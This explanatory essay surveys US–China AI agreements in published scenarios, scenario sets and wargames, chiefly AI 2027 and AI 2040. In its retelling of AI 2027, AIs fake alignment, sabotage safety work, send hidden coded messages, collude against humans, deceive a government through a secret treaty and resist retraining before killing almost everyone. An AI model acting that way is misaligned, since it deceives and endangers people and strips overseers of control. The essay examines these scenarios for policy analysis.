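# International AI agreements in published scenarios and strategic wargames

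## Scenarios, scenario sets and wargames: what they are and what each can show

Since 2023, forecasters, governments and research institutes have published detailed accounts of how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might develop over the next five to fifteen years, and have run games in which officials and experts act out such futures. Many of these include an international agreement on AI, most often between the United States and China. "Agreement" here means any mutual commitment between states on AI, from a hotline between two capitals to a treaty that limits how powerful AI systems may become. Some of the agreements last for years, but in other cases one government rejects the offer, or both sign and one cheats.

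People in government read this material. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, millions of people, including the US vice-president, JD Vance, have read *AI 2027* (2025), a forecast by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. British departments test their policies against scenarios that government scientists wrote for them. But a treaty in a forecast is a different sort of evidence from a treaty that a dozen players reached in a one-afternoon wargame.

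### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best human experts at almost every task. Many forecasters expect superintelligence to follow AGI soon because of an intelligence explosion, in which AI does most of the research that improves AI and each better system speeds up work on the next. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, counts AI research as automated once AI agents can make the whole process at least three times as fast.

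Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run AI. It matters to any agreement because inspectors can count chips, whereas ideas and software leave few traces. A country's lead is how far its best AI is ahead of a rival's, usually measured in months. In their scenario, Kokotajlo and colleagues gave China about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026 and put its best company about six months behind the American leader. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, told 80,000 Hours that a six-month gap matters little while progress is gradual, but that an intelligence explosion could turn it into an extremely large gap in capability.

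An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals other than those its developers intended. Misalignment gives two rival countries a shared reason to slow down, because an AI that escapes control threatens the country that built it as well as everyone else. Verification is how each party to an agreement checks that the others are keeping it. Defection is breaking the agreement, openly or in secret.

### The nuclear precedents

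Writers on AI agreements borrow much of their vocabulary from nuclear diplomacy. A nonproliferation regime, for example, is a set of rules that states with a dangerous technology use to keep it from spreading, usually in return for shared benefits.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, let five states keep their nuclear weapons. In return, they promised to share civilian nuclear technology and to negotiate on disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. Harvard's Belfer Center describes the treaty as the foundation of international nuclear governance, but the Center for Global Security Research (2025), at a US weapons laboratory, recorded fast-rising concern that the treaty's bargain is close to collapse.

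The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957 and grew out of President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. *Updating the 'Atoms for Peace' bargain for the new nuclear age* (Nephew and Bowen, 2025) recounts that the speech addressed both the use of nuclear weapons and their spread to more countries. The agency's inspectors monitor nuclear material at civilian sites to detect any diversion into weapons. They can report a breach, but the agency has no power of its own to punish one.

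The United States and the Soviet Union signed START in 1991, capping their long-range nuclear weapons and letting each side inspect the other's bases. Its successor, New START, also had caps and inspections, but the inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026, a few weeks after the Quincy Institute urged the Trump administration to accept Russia's offer of one more year.

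The Non-Proliferation Treaty keeps a technology from states that lack it, while START limits two rivals that both have it. An AI deal between Washington and Beijing would mostly resemble START, but would need something like the Non-Proliferation Treaty for other countries. In interview highlights published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo agrees that in both nuclear arms control and an AI deal, the leading power holds itself back to get an agreement. But Kokotajlo says a nuclear arsenal poses little danger to its owner, whereas a state could well lose control of its own AI. Kokotajlo sees a closer parallel in the Second World War, when American and Soviet staffs planned together constantly even as the Soviets spied on the Manhattan Project.

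### Forecasts, recommendations and strategic essays

A scenario forecast is a story with dated events that its authors offer as their best guess about the future. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. Its authors come mostly from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that Kokotajlo directs, and they wrote it for general readers. They started from the present day and wrote one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started over many times. After completing an ending in which the AI race continues, they added a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises.

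Working this way commits authors to a sequence of events. If they want a treaty in 2028, they have to decide who proposes it and what has changed in each capital by then, and readers can later compare the dates with what happened. The sequence may still be wrong. The *AI 2027* team wrote that "much of this is guesswork", and Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a national security publication, that the real future would probably differ from the story in many ways. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes April 2027 as the last point in the story that comes anywhere close to a robust prediction, because after it major governments will consider extreme moves. The treaties in *AI 2027* all come after that date, so they fall in the less predictable part of the story.

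A recommendation scenario has the same dated form but describes what its writers think should happen. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July 2026, sets out how the team thinks the US government should act. In the scenario, a US–China deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the main proposals are recommendations and that nearly everything else is a prediction of what would follow if governments adopted them. A single proposal can mix the two. For example, *AI 2040* recommends a cash dividend for citizens with some share for foreigners, but depicts a smaller foreign share than the team would like because the team thinks that is what would happen.

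Scenarios of this kind are good at showing what a deal would need. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes how the AI Futures Project, while writing one, wanted the two countries to pause before either had an AI that could outdo the best human programmers. The team then realised that a robust pause would depend on verification technology, much of which did not exist. It revised the earlier part of the scenario to include a crash programme to develop that technology, and changed its own policy priorities to match.

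Whether governments would agree to the plan is a separate question. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that individual authors gave the plan a 3–15% chance of happening, and that their analysis put the chance of the deal collapsing or suffering serious damage within ten years at about 48%. By late July, 80,000 Hours was reporting a 5–20% chance for the plan or something like it. Friedman objects that nobody can stress-test a policy by assuming the political transformation on which it depends. This objection weakens *AI 2040* as evidence that a deal is within reach, but it doesn't affect the point about verification, because two governments would need the equipment however they came to want the deal.

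A strategic essay argues for a policy and uses dated forecasts as premises. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the 165-page *Situational Awareness* in June 2024 for people who might shape American strategy. According to the abstract on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's page *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, a year. Together they give a tenfold gain every year. On that trend, with further gains from turning chatbots into agents, Aschenbrenner found AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". His geopolitical argument builds on these trends and is the weaker part of the essay. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the dated forecasts and found those about computing and energy more convincing than those about political coalitions, the group to which an agreement with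 China belongs.

### Scenario sets

A scenario set is a group of contrasting futures published together, usually without probabilities, so that others can test policies against them. One example is the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), used mainly by British civil servants. The office built its first set in 2023 with over 70 experts. They named five critical uncertainties, which are important factors that are hard to predict, and gave each one two extreme outcomes for 2030. This produced 32 possible combinations. The team removed all but 13 as incoherent, and the experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition has six uncertainties and five futures.

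Global cooperation is one of the six. It was included because cooperation on AI was judged to be important and its extent uncertain, and the stories describe what might accompany more or less of it. They do not estimate how likely it is, which the office put outside the scope of the work. The office also left out any intervention by the British government, so that officials can try out their own.

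The Centre for Future Generations built its scenarios from nine yes-or-no factors, which allow 512 combinations. One factor is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have a binding agreement that restricts AI development above some threshold. The team considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it. It discarded combinations with an arms race but no automated AI research because it thought them unrealistic. It also discarded those with powerful open models that nobody misuses, which it thought entirely plausible, because misuse matters more to policymakers. The number of futures in a scenario set that contain a treaty therefore depends on which futures were selected and doesn't show how likely a treaty is.

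These works also share contributors. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both co-wrote *AI 2027*, were among the 20 experts who commented on the Centre's drafts, and the Centre took some of its upper limits on compute from *AI 2027*. Where the two works describe a similar way of reaching a deal, the similarity is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

### Exercises and games

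In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator presents an invented crisis to a group of players, who discuss how to respond. The research institute RAND runs a series called "Day After AGI". RAND's Rich Girven counts 52 sessions on nine crisis scenarios, in which policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders spent more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per session at two hours each. Girven says the sessions are meant to improve preparedness, not to predict events. The organisers write the crisis in advance, and in one scenario it includes a huge Chinese programme to build AGI. Such sessions can show which options experienced people choose when time is short, and which options they find missing. Where the organisers have scripted China's moves, a session is not evidence of how Beijing would answer an American offer.

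In a wargame, players take the parts of rivals, and each side's moves affect the others. Intelligence Rising is a long-running example. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games in four years. It reports that AI races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial to avoiding catastrophe. These findings are useful as the considered impressions of people who watched many games, but they do not come from a controlled comparison.

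The AI Futures Project calls its game a tabletop exercise, but it is also a wargame because its players take rival roles. It lasts four hours and takes 8 to 14 people, and past players include researchers at AI companies, congressional staffers and journalists. The team values the game because each player pursues the interests of a role, so someone has a reason to look for loopholes in any treaty. Its weakness is that players rely on their own ideas of the people they play, so a congressional staffer playing Xi Jinping shows only how that staffer thinks Xi would act.

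The rules, including the starting conditions, matter just as much. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the team had run about 100 games, most of which open in the middle of a race. About ten open with the United States and China already informally agreed on seeking a deal, and those have gone much better on average. This result is evidence about what follows such an informal agreement, but not about how likely one is, because the organisers set it as a starting condition.

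### Why a detailed story is less likely than any of its steps

Suppose a story about an AI treaty has five steps. A serious accident frightens both governments; their leaders meet; they sign a limit on AI training; inspectors find a way to check it; and two years later both sides still comply. Give each step a 70% chance, provided the earlier ones have happened. The chance that the story has stayed on course is 49% after two steps, 34% after three and 24% after four. For the whole story it is

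0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17.

Although each step is more likely than not, the whole story has only about a one in six chance of happening. Adding detail can only lower that chance. Readers tend to feel that detail makes a story more likely, because people give higher odds to events they can easily imagine, an effect the AI Futures Project warns about. The published estimates for *AI 2040* also have to be multiplied. If the deal has a 3–15% chance of happening and then a 52% chance of lasting ten years in good order, the chance of both is about 2–8%.

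The 17% is the chance of that one story, however, not of a treaty, which governments could reach in other ways. If eight mutually exclusive stories each ended in a treaty and had a 5% chance of coming true, the chance of a treaty would be at least 40%.

Writing a scenario can expose a bad plan even if the scenario is improbable. The AI Futures Project compares it to making a general say which army lands on which beach, and what happens when the enemy counterattacks. Someone who proposes an international agreement in the abstract can forget that both countries would look for ways out of it, which is harder to forget when writing the next year of the story. The team treats failure to write any plausible story in which a proposal works as a serious warning, and success as a minimum standard. It also concedes that a story doesn't show which parts its authors are sure of, or which parts the outcome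 depends on. Probabilities have to be stated separately, and most of the works in the table below give none for an agreement.

| Case | Date | Author | Kind of source | Does an agreement appear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | June 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Strategic essay | Yes, as an offer to China once the US has a lead |
| Intelligence Rising | Study from 2024 | Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Wargame | Depends on the players |
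| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Scenario forecast | Yes, in both endings |
| Advanced AI futures | 2025 | Centre for Future Generations | Scenario set | Yes, in one of five scenarios |
| Day After AGI | 2025 | RAND | Tabletop exercise | Left to the players |
| AI Futures Project game | In use by April 2025 | AI Futures Project | Wargame | In some games; about ten start from an informal one |
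| *AI Scenarios 2030* | June 2026 | Government Office for Science | Scenario set | International standards in one of five futures |
| *AI 2040* | July 2026 | AI Futures Project | Recommendation scenario | Yes, as the centre of the plan |

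## AI 2027: the Chinese offers that Washington turns down

The AI Futures Project's forecast *AI 2027* has two endings, "race" and "slowdown". In both, the United States and China eventually sign a treaty that their AIs negotiate in 2028 or 2029. People have five earlier chances to make a deal, between August 2027 and February 2028, but take none of them.

### OpenBrain and DeepCent

Kokotajlo and colleagues invented two companies to avoid singling out real ones. OpenBrain leads in the US, three to nine months ahead of its domestic rivals, and DeepCent leads in China. OpenBrain focuses on AIs that can do AI research, and names its models Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on. In mid-2026 China's leader, identified only as the General Secretary, starts merging the country's AI efforts into one project under DeepCent. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2. The US president responds with cyberattacks,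 which do little damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan.

AI 2027 measures the race by how much AI speeds up research. A speed-up of 10x means that a company improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in ten weeks without AI. By August 2027 the American speed-up is 25x and the Chinese 10x. DeepCent is two months behind, which at the American rate equals about four years of research without AI, and the gap grows each month by another 15 months of such research. China has 10% of the world's AI compute, while OpenBrain alone has 20% and all US companies together have 70%. China's one advantage is that most of its compute already serves a single project.

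In September OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research and is misaligned. Safety staff find signs that it is sabotaging their work, and in October a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company executives and government officials then votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits into two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain goes back to weaker models whose reasoning people can read, and humans stay in control.

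### August and October 2027: before the vote

In August the White House realises that AIs now do most of the research that improves AI, and officials draw up emergency plans. One would use the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over private industry, to hand other companies' data centres to OpenBrain. Another covers military strikes on Chinese data centres. Diplomats consider what an arms control treaty for AI might look like, including whether the two countries could avoid nuclear war if AI undermined deterrence, and whether they could halt research together if someone found evidence of an AI going rogue. They see some grounds for hope, because large data centres are hard to hide and nuclear treaties provide a starting point. But officials prefer to extend America's lead.

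Chinese leaders make much the same assessment, but they are in a worse position. New American export controls on chips will probably widen America's lead, and China has just lost its last spy inside OpenBrain. Doves in Beijing suggest another theft. Hawks want action against Taiwan, where TSMC produces over 80% of American AI chips. China also makes overtures to US diplomats about arms control, but these "lead nowhere". AI 2027 does not describe what China proposed or who turned it down.

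After the October leak, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. In Washington, those who want to keep using Agent-4 argue that slowing down would sacrifice the lead. They say the government could slow down without losing it only by sabotaging DeepCent, probably with military strikes, or by negotiating an "eleventh-hour treaty", and they consider both extreme and unlikely. It is odd that they dismiss a treaty when China has just publicly demanded a pause, and nobody in the story asks Beijing what terms it would accept.

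### November 2027, race ending: "Why stop when we are winning?"

A month after the vote to carry on, DeepCent is three months behind OpenBrain. The General Secretary fears that the United States could soon use its AI to bring about regime change in China. He is also scared by the case Chinese safety researchers have made to him about AI misalignment. He offers "unprecedented concessions", which *AI 2027* does not specify, in return for a treaty to pause AI development. Most Americans favour talks, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why he should stop when America is winning, and he agrees with them.

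When the president and his advisers refuse this offer, a misaligned AI has already shaped what they believe about the danger. Agent-5, built to serve the ends of its creator, Agent-4, is at work inside OpenBrain. It is better at company politics than any group of people, and it makes sure that the committee sees reassuring evidence and nothing that would make it stop.

### December 2027 and February 2028, slowdown ending

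In the other branch, OpenBrain loses its lead by replacing Agent-4 with a safer AI. Agent-4 sped up research 70x, but the replacement manages only 20x, and by December DeepCent has caught up. By then the president has used the Defense Production Act to give OpenBrain most of the compute of five trailing companies, raising its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. The two sides have equally capable AIs, but OpenBrain has five times the compute. Brilliant Chinese engineers could once make up for a shortage of chips, but AIs now do all the research in both countries, and China's leaders fear that America will build a lead they can never close. They want a mutual slowdown and are considering war if they can't get one.

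Diplomats debate five options:

- do nothing;
- go to war;
- pause AI development;
- merge the two countries' research into one international project, on the model of CERN, the European physics laboratory, or Intelsat, which began as a satellite network that many governments owned jointly;
- set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency to monitor alignment and dangerous uses.

The two governments reach no agreement, although engineers in both countries have been working on ways to enforce one and think they could succeed. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the main problem political because neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither is convinced that the enforcement equipment would expose cheating by the other. The second reason is at least partly technical, since a government that had tested the equipment for some years might trust it. Washington then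 tightens export controls and unilaterally requires all chips to carry location trackers and other tamper-resistant controls, similar to the hardware a treaty would have needed.

By February 2028 the extra compute has given OpenBrain a small lead over the Chinese project, with a speed-up of 200x against 150x, and American cyberattacks are slowing the Chinese project by 40%. The president asks OpenBrain's newest model, Safer-3, for strategic advice. It says he could hold back and let China overtake, race until America can crush China, or make a deal that gives each side most of what it wants and lowers the risk of war. China is already making vague threats of war. The president chooses to race, under the slogan "We win, they lose". He reasons that China may not fight, and that if it does, the two sides can probably make a deal before the war turns nuclear, which removes most of the pressure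 to make one now.

### Why the side that is ahead refuses

In both endings, China wants limits because it expects to fall further behind, and American leaders refuse because they expect to get further ahead. Because both governments are thinking about where they will be in a year, parity in December changes little. OpenBrain has five times as much compute and will soon lead again, as both governments expect.

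It is less obvious why no Chinese offer is good enough, since a desperate government can concede a great deal and a race is dangerous even for the winner. Some invented numbers show when a deal could benefit both sides. Suppose victory is worth 100 points and both governments give the United States an 80% chance of winning. If the race carries no other risk, it is worth 80 points to the United States and 20 to China, and no division of the 100 points leaves both better off. Now suppose both see a 25% chance that racing ends in a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing, such as a nuclear war or an AI takeover. The race is then worth only 60 points to the United States and 15 to China. A deal that avoided the race would leave 25 points to share, so many different bargains would suit both.

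In *AI 2027*, however, the two governments judge the risk differently. If Beijing puts the chance of disaster at 25% and Washington puts it at 5%, racing is now worth 15 points to China and 76 to the United States. That totals 91, leaving only 9 to bargain over. If each side also values any deal a tenth lower because the other might cheat, the deal is worth 90, less than the 91 from racing, so no terms can satisfy both.

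The story fits this account fairly well, because the two governments become frightened at different times. In the race ending, the General Secretary is frightened in November, when the American committee has just been celebrating its lead. In the slowdown ending, the Americans are frightened in October, before any serious negotiation, and by November OpenBrain believes it is on the right track. DeepCent suspects its own model in January 2028 but cannot slow down without falling further behind, and the Chinese leadership settles for a quick fix. A deal would have been easier if both governments had been frightened in the same month, or if they had already had a way to check on each other that both trusted.

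### Is it plausible that every human negotiation fails?

The AI 2027 team did try to write a more cooperative version, co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's episode *50* (2026), an interview for a podcast on AI safety research. For a while they worked on a good ending that did not depend on solving alignment in a slowdown of two or three months, but they had trouble writing anything that seemed realistic because the necessary assumptions about geopolitics were very hard to make. Lifland also said that on the main points, including the role of governments, the team tried to depict what it thought most likely. The refusals therefore reflect the team's considered judgement, though its members concede that they are not China experts.

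Kokotajlo and colleagues report that the scenario was also informed by about 25 tabletop exercises and by feedback from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts on AI governance. On another page of the same site, the AI Futures Project says that "more than a dozen" exercises informed the scenario and that it has run over 30 in all. The team reports cyberattacks in every game, an invasion of Taiwan in some and a world war in a few. Most of the games start in mid-race, with the theft already done and China close behind, so they are a reasonable guide to how people behave at that stage but can't show whether diplomacy could have worked earlier.

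Writing a story one step at a time also tends to leave out deals. Lifland told AXRP that if a drastic event has a 3% chance each month, a writer who always picks the likeliest outcome will never include it, and the story will be too calm. He thinks the team probably should have included more such events. The same applies to treaties. The slowdown ending contains four openings, in August, October, December and February. Suppose each had a 20% chance of producing a deal. "No deal" would be the best guess every time, but the chance of four failures in a row would be

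0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41,

and some deal would be more likely than not. This treats the openings as independent, which flatters diplomacy, since the same president faces much the same incentives each time. Still, four plausible refusals do not add up to a prediction that people will never agree.

The negotiators also have little time, with only six months between the first overtures and the president's final choice. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the AI progress they place in 2027 could plausibly run up to five times slower. At the slowest of those speeds, the six months would become two and a half years, which would leave time to build and test inspection equipment, and perhaps for a new president to take office. Nobody in the story proposes a smaller agreement, such as a hotline or a promise to report accidents, which would require the leading side to give up much less than a pause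 would.

AI 2027 does not present the refusals as wise. It does not endorse many of the choices in either ending, although it considers the vote to slow down better than the vote to race. It describes the slowdown ending as a way to muddle through with a good deal of luck.

### How the authors' dates have moved

Kokotajlo and colleagues regard their forecast up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because it mostly extends existing trends in compute and test scores. After that, AIs in the scenario begin to speed up their own development, and "AI 2027" compares forecasting this period to predicting the course of a third world war. The refused offers and the treaties both fall in this later period.

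The title also suggests more confidence in the year than the authors had. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI at publication, but that their medians, the dates by which they thought it 50% likely, were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028. Lifland told AXRP, in an interview recorded before the revisions of April and August 2026, that it had later moved to about 2030.

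Those revisions brought the dates forward again. They concern an earlier milestone, the automated coder, which arrives when a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) found that real progress was roughly 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, a few months after a similar AI appears in the story. The team's forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows it down, so the dates do not account for the chance of a deal.

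The same update compared the scenario's picture of China in mid-2026 with actual events. The technology roughly matched. Chinese models were about four months behind on one combined index of test results, against six months in the story, and 12% still seemed a reasonable estimate of China's share of world compute. But the update found no sign that the Communist Party had merged the country's AI projects or given them high priority, and it concluded that the events of the chapter "China Wakes Up" had not yet happened. In the story, those events come a year before the first overtures. A leader who had not yet committed himself to the race would have less reason to fear losing it, and might not be offering concessions by the autumn of 2027.

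## AI 2027: the treaties that the AIs negotiate

Both endings of *AI 2027* include a treaty, but only after the two governments have handed most of their strategy, diplomacy and weapons design to superintelligent AIs. The treaty comes in July 2028 in the slowdown ending, five months after the president chose to race, and in 2029 in the race ending. In both endings the AIs draft the terms, and at least one government does not know what it has really agreed to.

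### June 2028: a summit about China's AI

In April 2028 OpenBrain builds Safer-4, its first superintelligence. People at the company disagree about whether it is aligned, though later events suggest it is. China's DeepCent-2 is misaligned and hides it. At a summit in June, Safer-4 advises some American delegates through earpieces, while the Chinese delegates consult DeepCent-2 on custom laptops. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the human formalities as a cover for talks that the AIs steer.

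Safer-4 strongly suspects that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be aligned. American diplomats pass this on and offer to prove it if China lets them examine the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse. The Americans then offer a set of tests that China could run in its own data centres. China has older models build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. The conversation breaks down when the Americans ask how long DeepCent-2 has been in charge of security in those data centres.

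Both sides behave sensibly here. China has no reason to believe evidence from a rival's AI, and handing over the weights of its best model would give that rival a copy. But China cannot get better evidence, because its own AI guards the computers that any test would run on.

### July 2028: a public treaty and a secret one

DeepCent-2 then makes Safer-4 an offer without the Chinese government's knowledge. It hides the message in something it could later deny, such as coded phrases in public writing. It admits that it cares nothing for China, that it wants to keep gathering power, compute and certain kinds of information forever, and that it would betray the Chinese population for little in return. Safer-4 replies that its own alignment training worked and that it serves its American masters.

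The two AIs divide the resources of outer space according to power. Safer-4 and the United States are stronger, so they get most of them, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 hardly cares what happens on Earth, so it agrees to let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government with an American puppet state in return for a few more percent of space.

*AI 2027* gives no figures for the split, but Gatlen's critique of the scenario, *AI 2027 response*, offers odds that illustrate such a bargain. Suppose that in a fight the American AI has a 40% chance of winning, the Chinese AI has a 10% chance, and there is a 50% chance that they destroy each other. If each AI values space in proportion to how much it gets, fighting is worth 40% of space to the American AI and 10% to the Chinese AI. Any split that gives each of them more than that is better for both, and an 80-20 split preserves their relative strength.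 The AIs must roughly agree on the odds, though, which the two governments could not do a few months earlier.

Because neither AI trusts the other, they also need a way to enforce the bargain. They decide to design a new AI together, Consensus-1, whose first duty is to enforce the treaty, even against later orders or attempts to retrain it. They will also design chips that can run only this AI, and both countries will swap their old chips for new ones under international monitoring. Dai (2008) had earlier described a similar idea in *trade or merge?*, comparing two AIs to two companies that can either trade or merge. Dai suggested that AIs might prefer to merge by creating a third AI, which would save them the costs of bargaining and of enforcing contracts.

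Governments would not sign a treaty that gives away outer space and the Chinese state, so the AIs also write a "decoy", a peace treaty that gives both countries nearly everything they want. Consensus-1 enforces both the decoy and the secret bargain, so when Chinese officials install it to enforce the peace treaty, they also put the secret bargain into force without knowing it. DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, which goes ahead, so the American government knowingly deceives the Chinese one.

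### August 2028 to 2030: what each government gets

Chip factories convert to the new design in August. The two countries replace their existing chips gradually and at a matching pace, so that both finish at about the same time and neither gains by backing out. This takes several months, but tensions ease at once, partly because both sides can replace their most important chips first. By October the new chips are a significant minority of the total.

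The treaty also helps the American administration politically. In March the vice-president is trailing badly in the presidential race, and most voters want AI development to stop. By September he leads by five points, and in November he wins easily. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the recovery to the treaty, a slower arms build-up and more openness about AI. Voters never learn that the president turned down a deal in February or that the treaty has a secret half.

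China's leaders do much worse. Around 2030, large pro-democracy protests break out, and the Communist Party's own AI systems sabotage its attempt to suppress them. A bloodless coup supported by drones follows, and then elections are held. The AIs on both sides had planned it for years. Other countries have similar transitions and join a world government that is called the United Nations but is plainly under American control. The Chinese government has kept to the treaty for about two years and has lost power because of it. In the other ending, the General Secretary feared exactly this when he offered concessions in November 2027. A real Chinese leader who knew the story would have good reason to refuse an AI that the two countries' AIs had designed together.

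### Why a defector would have to fight its own chips

Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that this kind of treaty needs no trust or goodwill. A country that defects after replacing 30% of its chips would have to fight both that part of its own infrastructure, which now runs an AI loyal to the treaty, and all of its adversary's. Cheating in secret is also dangerous, because the country's own treaty-bound machines will search for hidden data centres.

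If two powers each have a strength of 100, a defector fights on even terms before the replacement starts. Once 30% has been replaced, the defector has 70 left and faces 130, made up of the replaced 30 and the other power's 100.

The two countries in the story are not equal, however. In December 2027 OpenBrain had five times as much compute as China. If compute is a rough measure of strength, the United States has 100 and China 20, and the outcome depends on who defects:

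| Share of chips replaced in each country | If China defects | If the United States defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 against 100 | 100 against 20 |
| 30% | 14 against 106 | 70 against 50 |
| 40% | 12 against 108 | 60 against 60 |
| 60% | 8 against 112 | 40 against 80 |

With 30% of chips replaced, the mechanism restrains China, which was already too weak to defect, but the United States could still break the treaty and expect to win until the share reaches 40%. On these numbers, a country that has replaced more than half of its chips cannot win, however strong it was before. This fits AI 2027's description of the treaty as secure when a supermajority of chips on both sides run the new AI. Compute is a rough proxy for missiles and robots, and a war could be ruinous even for the likely winner. Still, China, as the weaker country, is exposed during the early months and would have to rely on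 something other than Consensus-1 for protection.

### What the enforcement argument assumes

All of this depends on Consensus-1 obeying the treaty. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that nobody can build such an AI today, but that it will be easy once researchers know how to align superintelligences. Developers already try to train AIs to follow a written specification of good behaviour, and AI 2027 argues that a method that reliably made a superintelligence follow one would work just as well with a treaty.

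The inference is reasonable, but its condition is very hard to meet. If Consensus-1 only appears to be loyal, the arithmetic in the table is bad for everyone, because each new chip moves strength from the two governments to an AI that neither controls. Beyond the halfway point, they could not take it back.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines how a country with very powerful AI could convince others that it will not trample them, reports that existing training methods sometimes fail to produce the behaviour developers specified. It also lists several unsolved technical problems in showing another country that an AI has a given property. The June summit failed over how to show this, and Consensus-1 does not solve the problem, because someone still has to confirm that the new AI is what its designers say it is.

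The closest scholarly proposal, Maas and Olasunkanmi's *Treaty-Following AI* (2025), is more modest. It suggests that states deploy AI agents that obey their own government except when an order would break a particular treaty. Each country would keep its own AIs, and human negotiators would write the treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi think this could make agreements easier to reach, because states would need fewer intrusive inspections and could make promises that hold even if they later change their minds. But they warn that AI systems are hard to bind to any set of constraints, and cite tests in which leading models resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets despite direct orders not to. *Mind The Gap* (2026) finds a technical gap in the proposal, which assumes that an AI can reflect on the law and decide to refuse an illegal instruction.

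Even a loyal Consensus-1 reduces governments' control over AI. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), an AI's commitment may be credible only to the extent that humans cannot intervene, which gives people a reason to delegate more to it. This is why Consensus-1 ignores later orders and retraining. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* adds that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it probably could not merge with one that doesn't. If so, a government that wants this sort of treaty has to give up the ability to shut down its AI. *AI 2027* is vague about how much control the Americans lose. In July the chips can run only Consensus-1, but by August they can run any AI that complies with the treaty, and in 2029 Americans are still consulting a successor to Safer-4.

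### 2029 in the race ending: the same treaty from two misaligned AIs

In the race ending, the American AI, Agent-5, secretly works for the misaligned Agent-4. Early in 2028 DeepCent-2 realises what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same in Agent-5's position. The two AIs have different goals but agree to support each other against humans. Agent-5 then persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AIs make the same case about the United States in Beijing. Both countries build swarms of drones, missile interceptors and robot factories, which horrifies the rest of the world.

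The AIs then propose a way to end the arms race they have stoked. After long debate, the two countries agree in 2029 to end the build-up and use AI peacefully for everyone's benefit. The agreement centres on a successor to both AIs, again called Consensus-1, which is supposed to want America, China and everyone else to flourish. The AIs of both countries design it and its hardware together. International monitors watch as America ceremoniously replaces Agent-5 with Consensus-1 on all its chips, and China replaces its own AI in the same way.

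Consensus-1 inherits the goals of the two misaligned AIs that negotiated the treaty. They make a real compromise because neither wants a war. The treaty leaves no rival AI that might warn people or defend them, and in 2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone.

### Why people in the story cannot tell the treaties apart

International monitors check that both countries have installed the new chips, and in both endings they have. An honest inspection therefore gives the same result whether the treaty keeps humans alive or leads to their deaths. To tell the two treaties apart, inspectors would have to find out what Consensus-1 will do years later, and only the AIs that built it have the expertise to judge that.

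Daily life doesn't help people tell the two endings apart either. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the economy after each AI's release in almost the same sentences. Tax revenue soars, new medicines arrive quickly, and AIs in government manage job losses so skilfully that people are happy to be replaced. In the race ending, Consensus-1 waits unusually long before it acts, and people grow more confident with each quiet week.

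In the slowdown ending, the White House does know about the secret bargain, but only what Safer-4 has told it. AIs wrote most of the tests and arguments offered as evidence that Safer-4 is safe, and the safety staff know that if it is misaligned they will find out too late. A lying AI could have given the president an equally convincing report. The two endings diverged months before the treaty, when OpenBrain, in the slowdown ending, gave up Agent-4 and went back to models whose reasoning people could read. Those models helped build the next ones, which gave the Americans some grounds for trust that an inspection in 2029 could not have provided.

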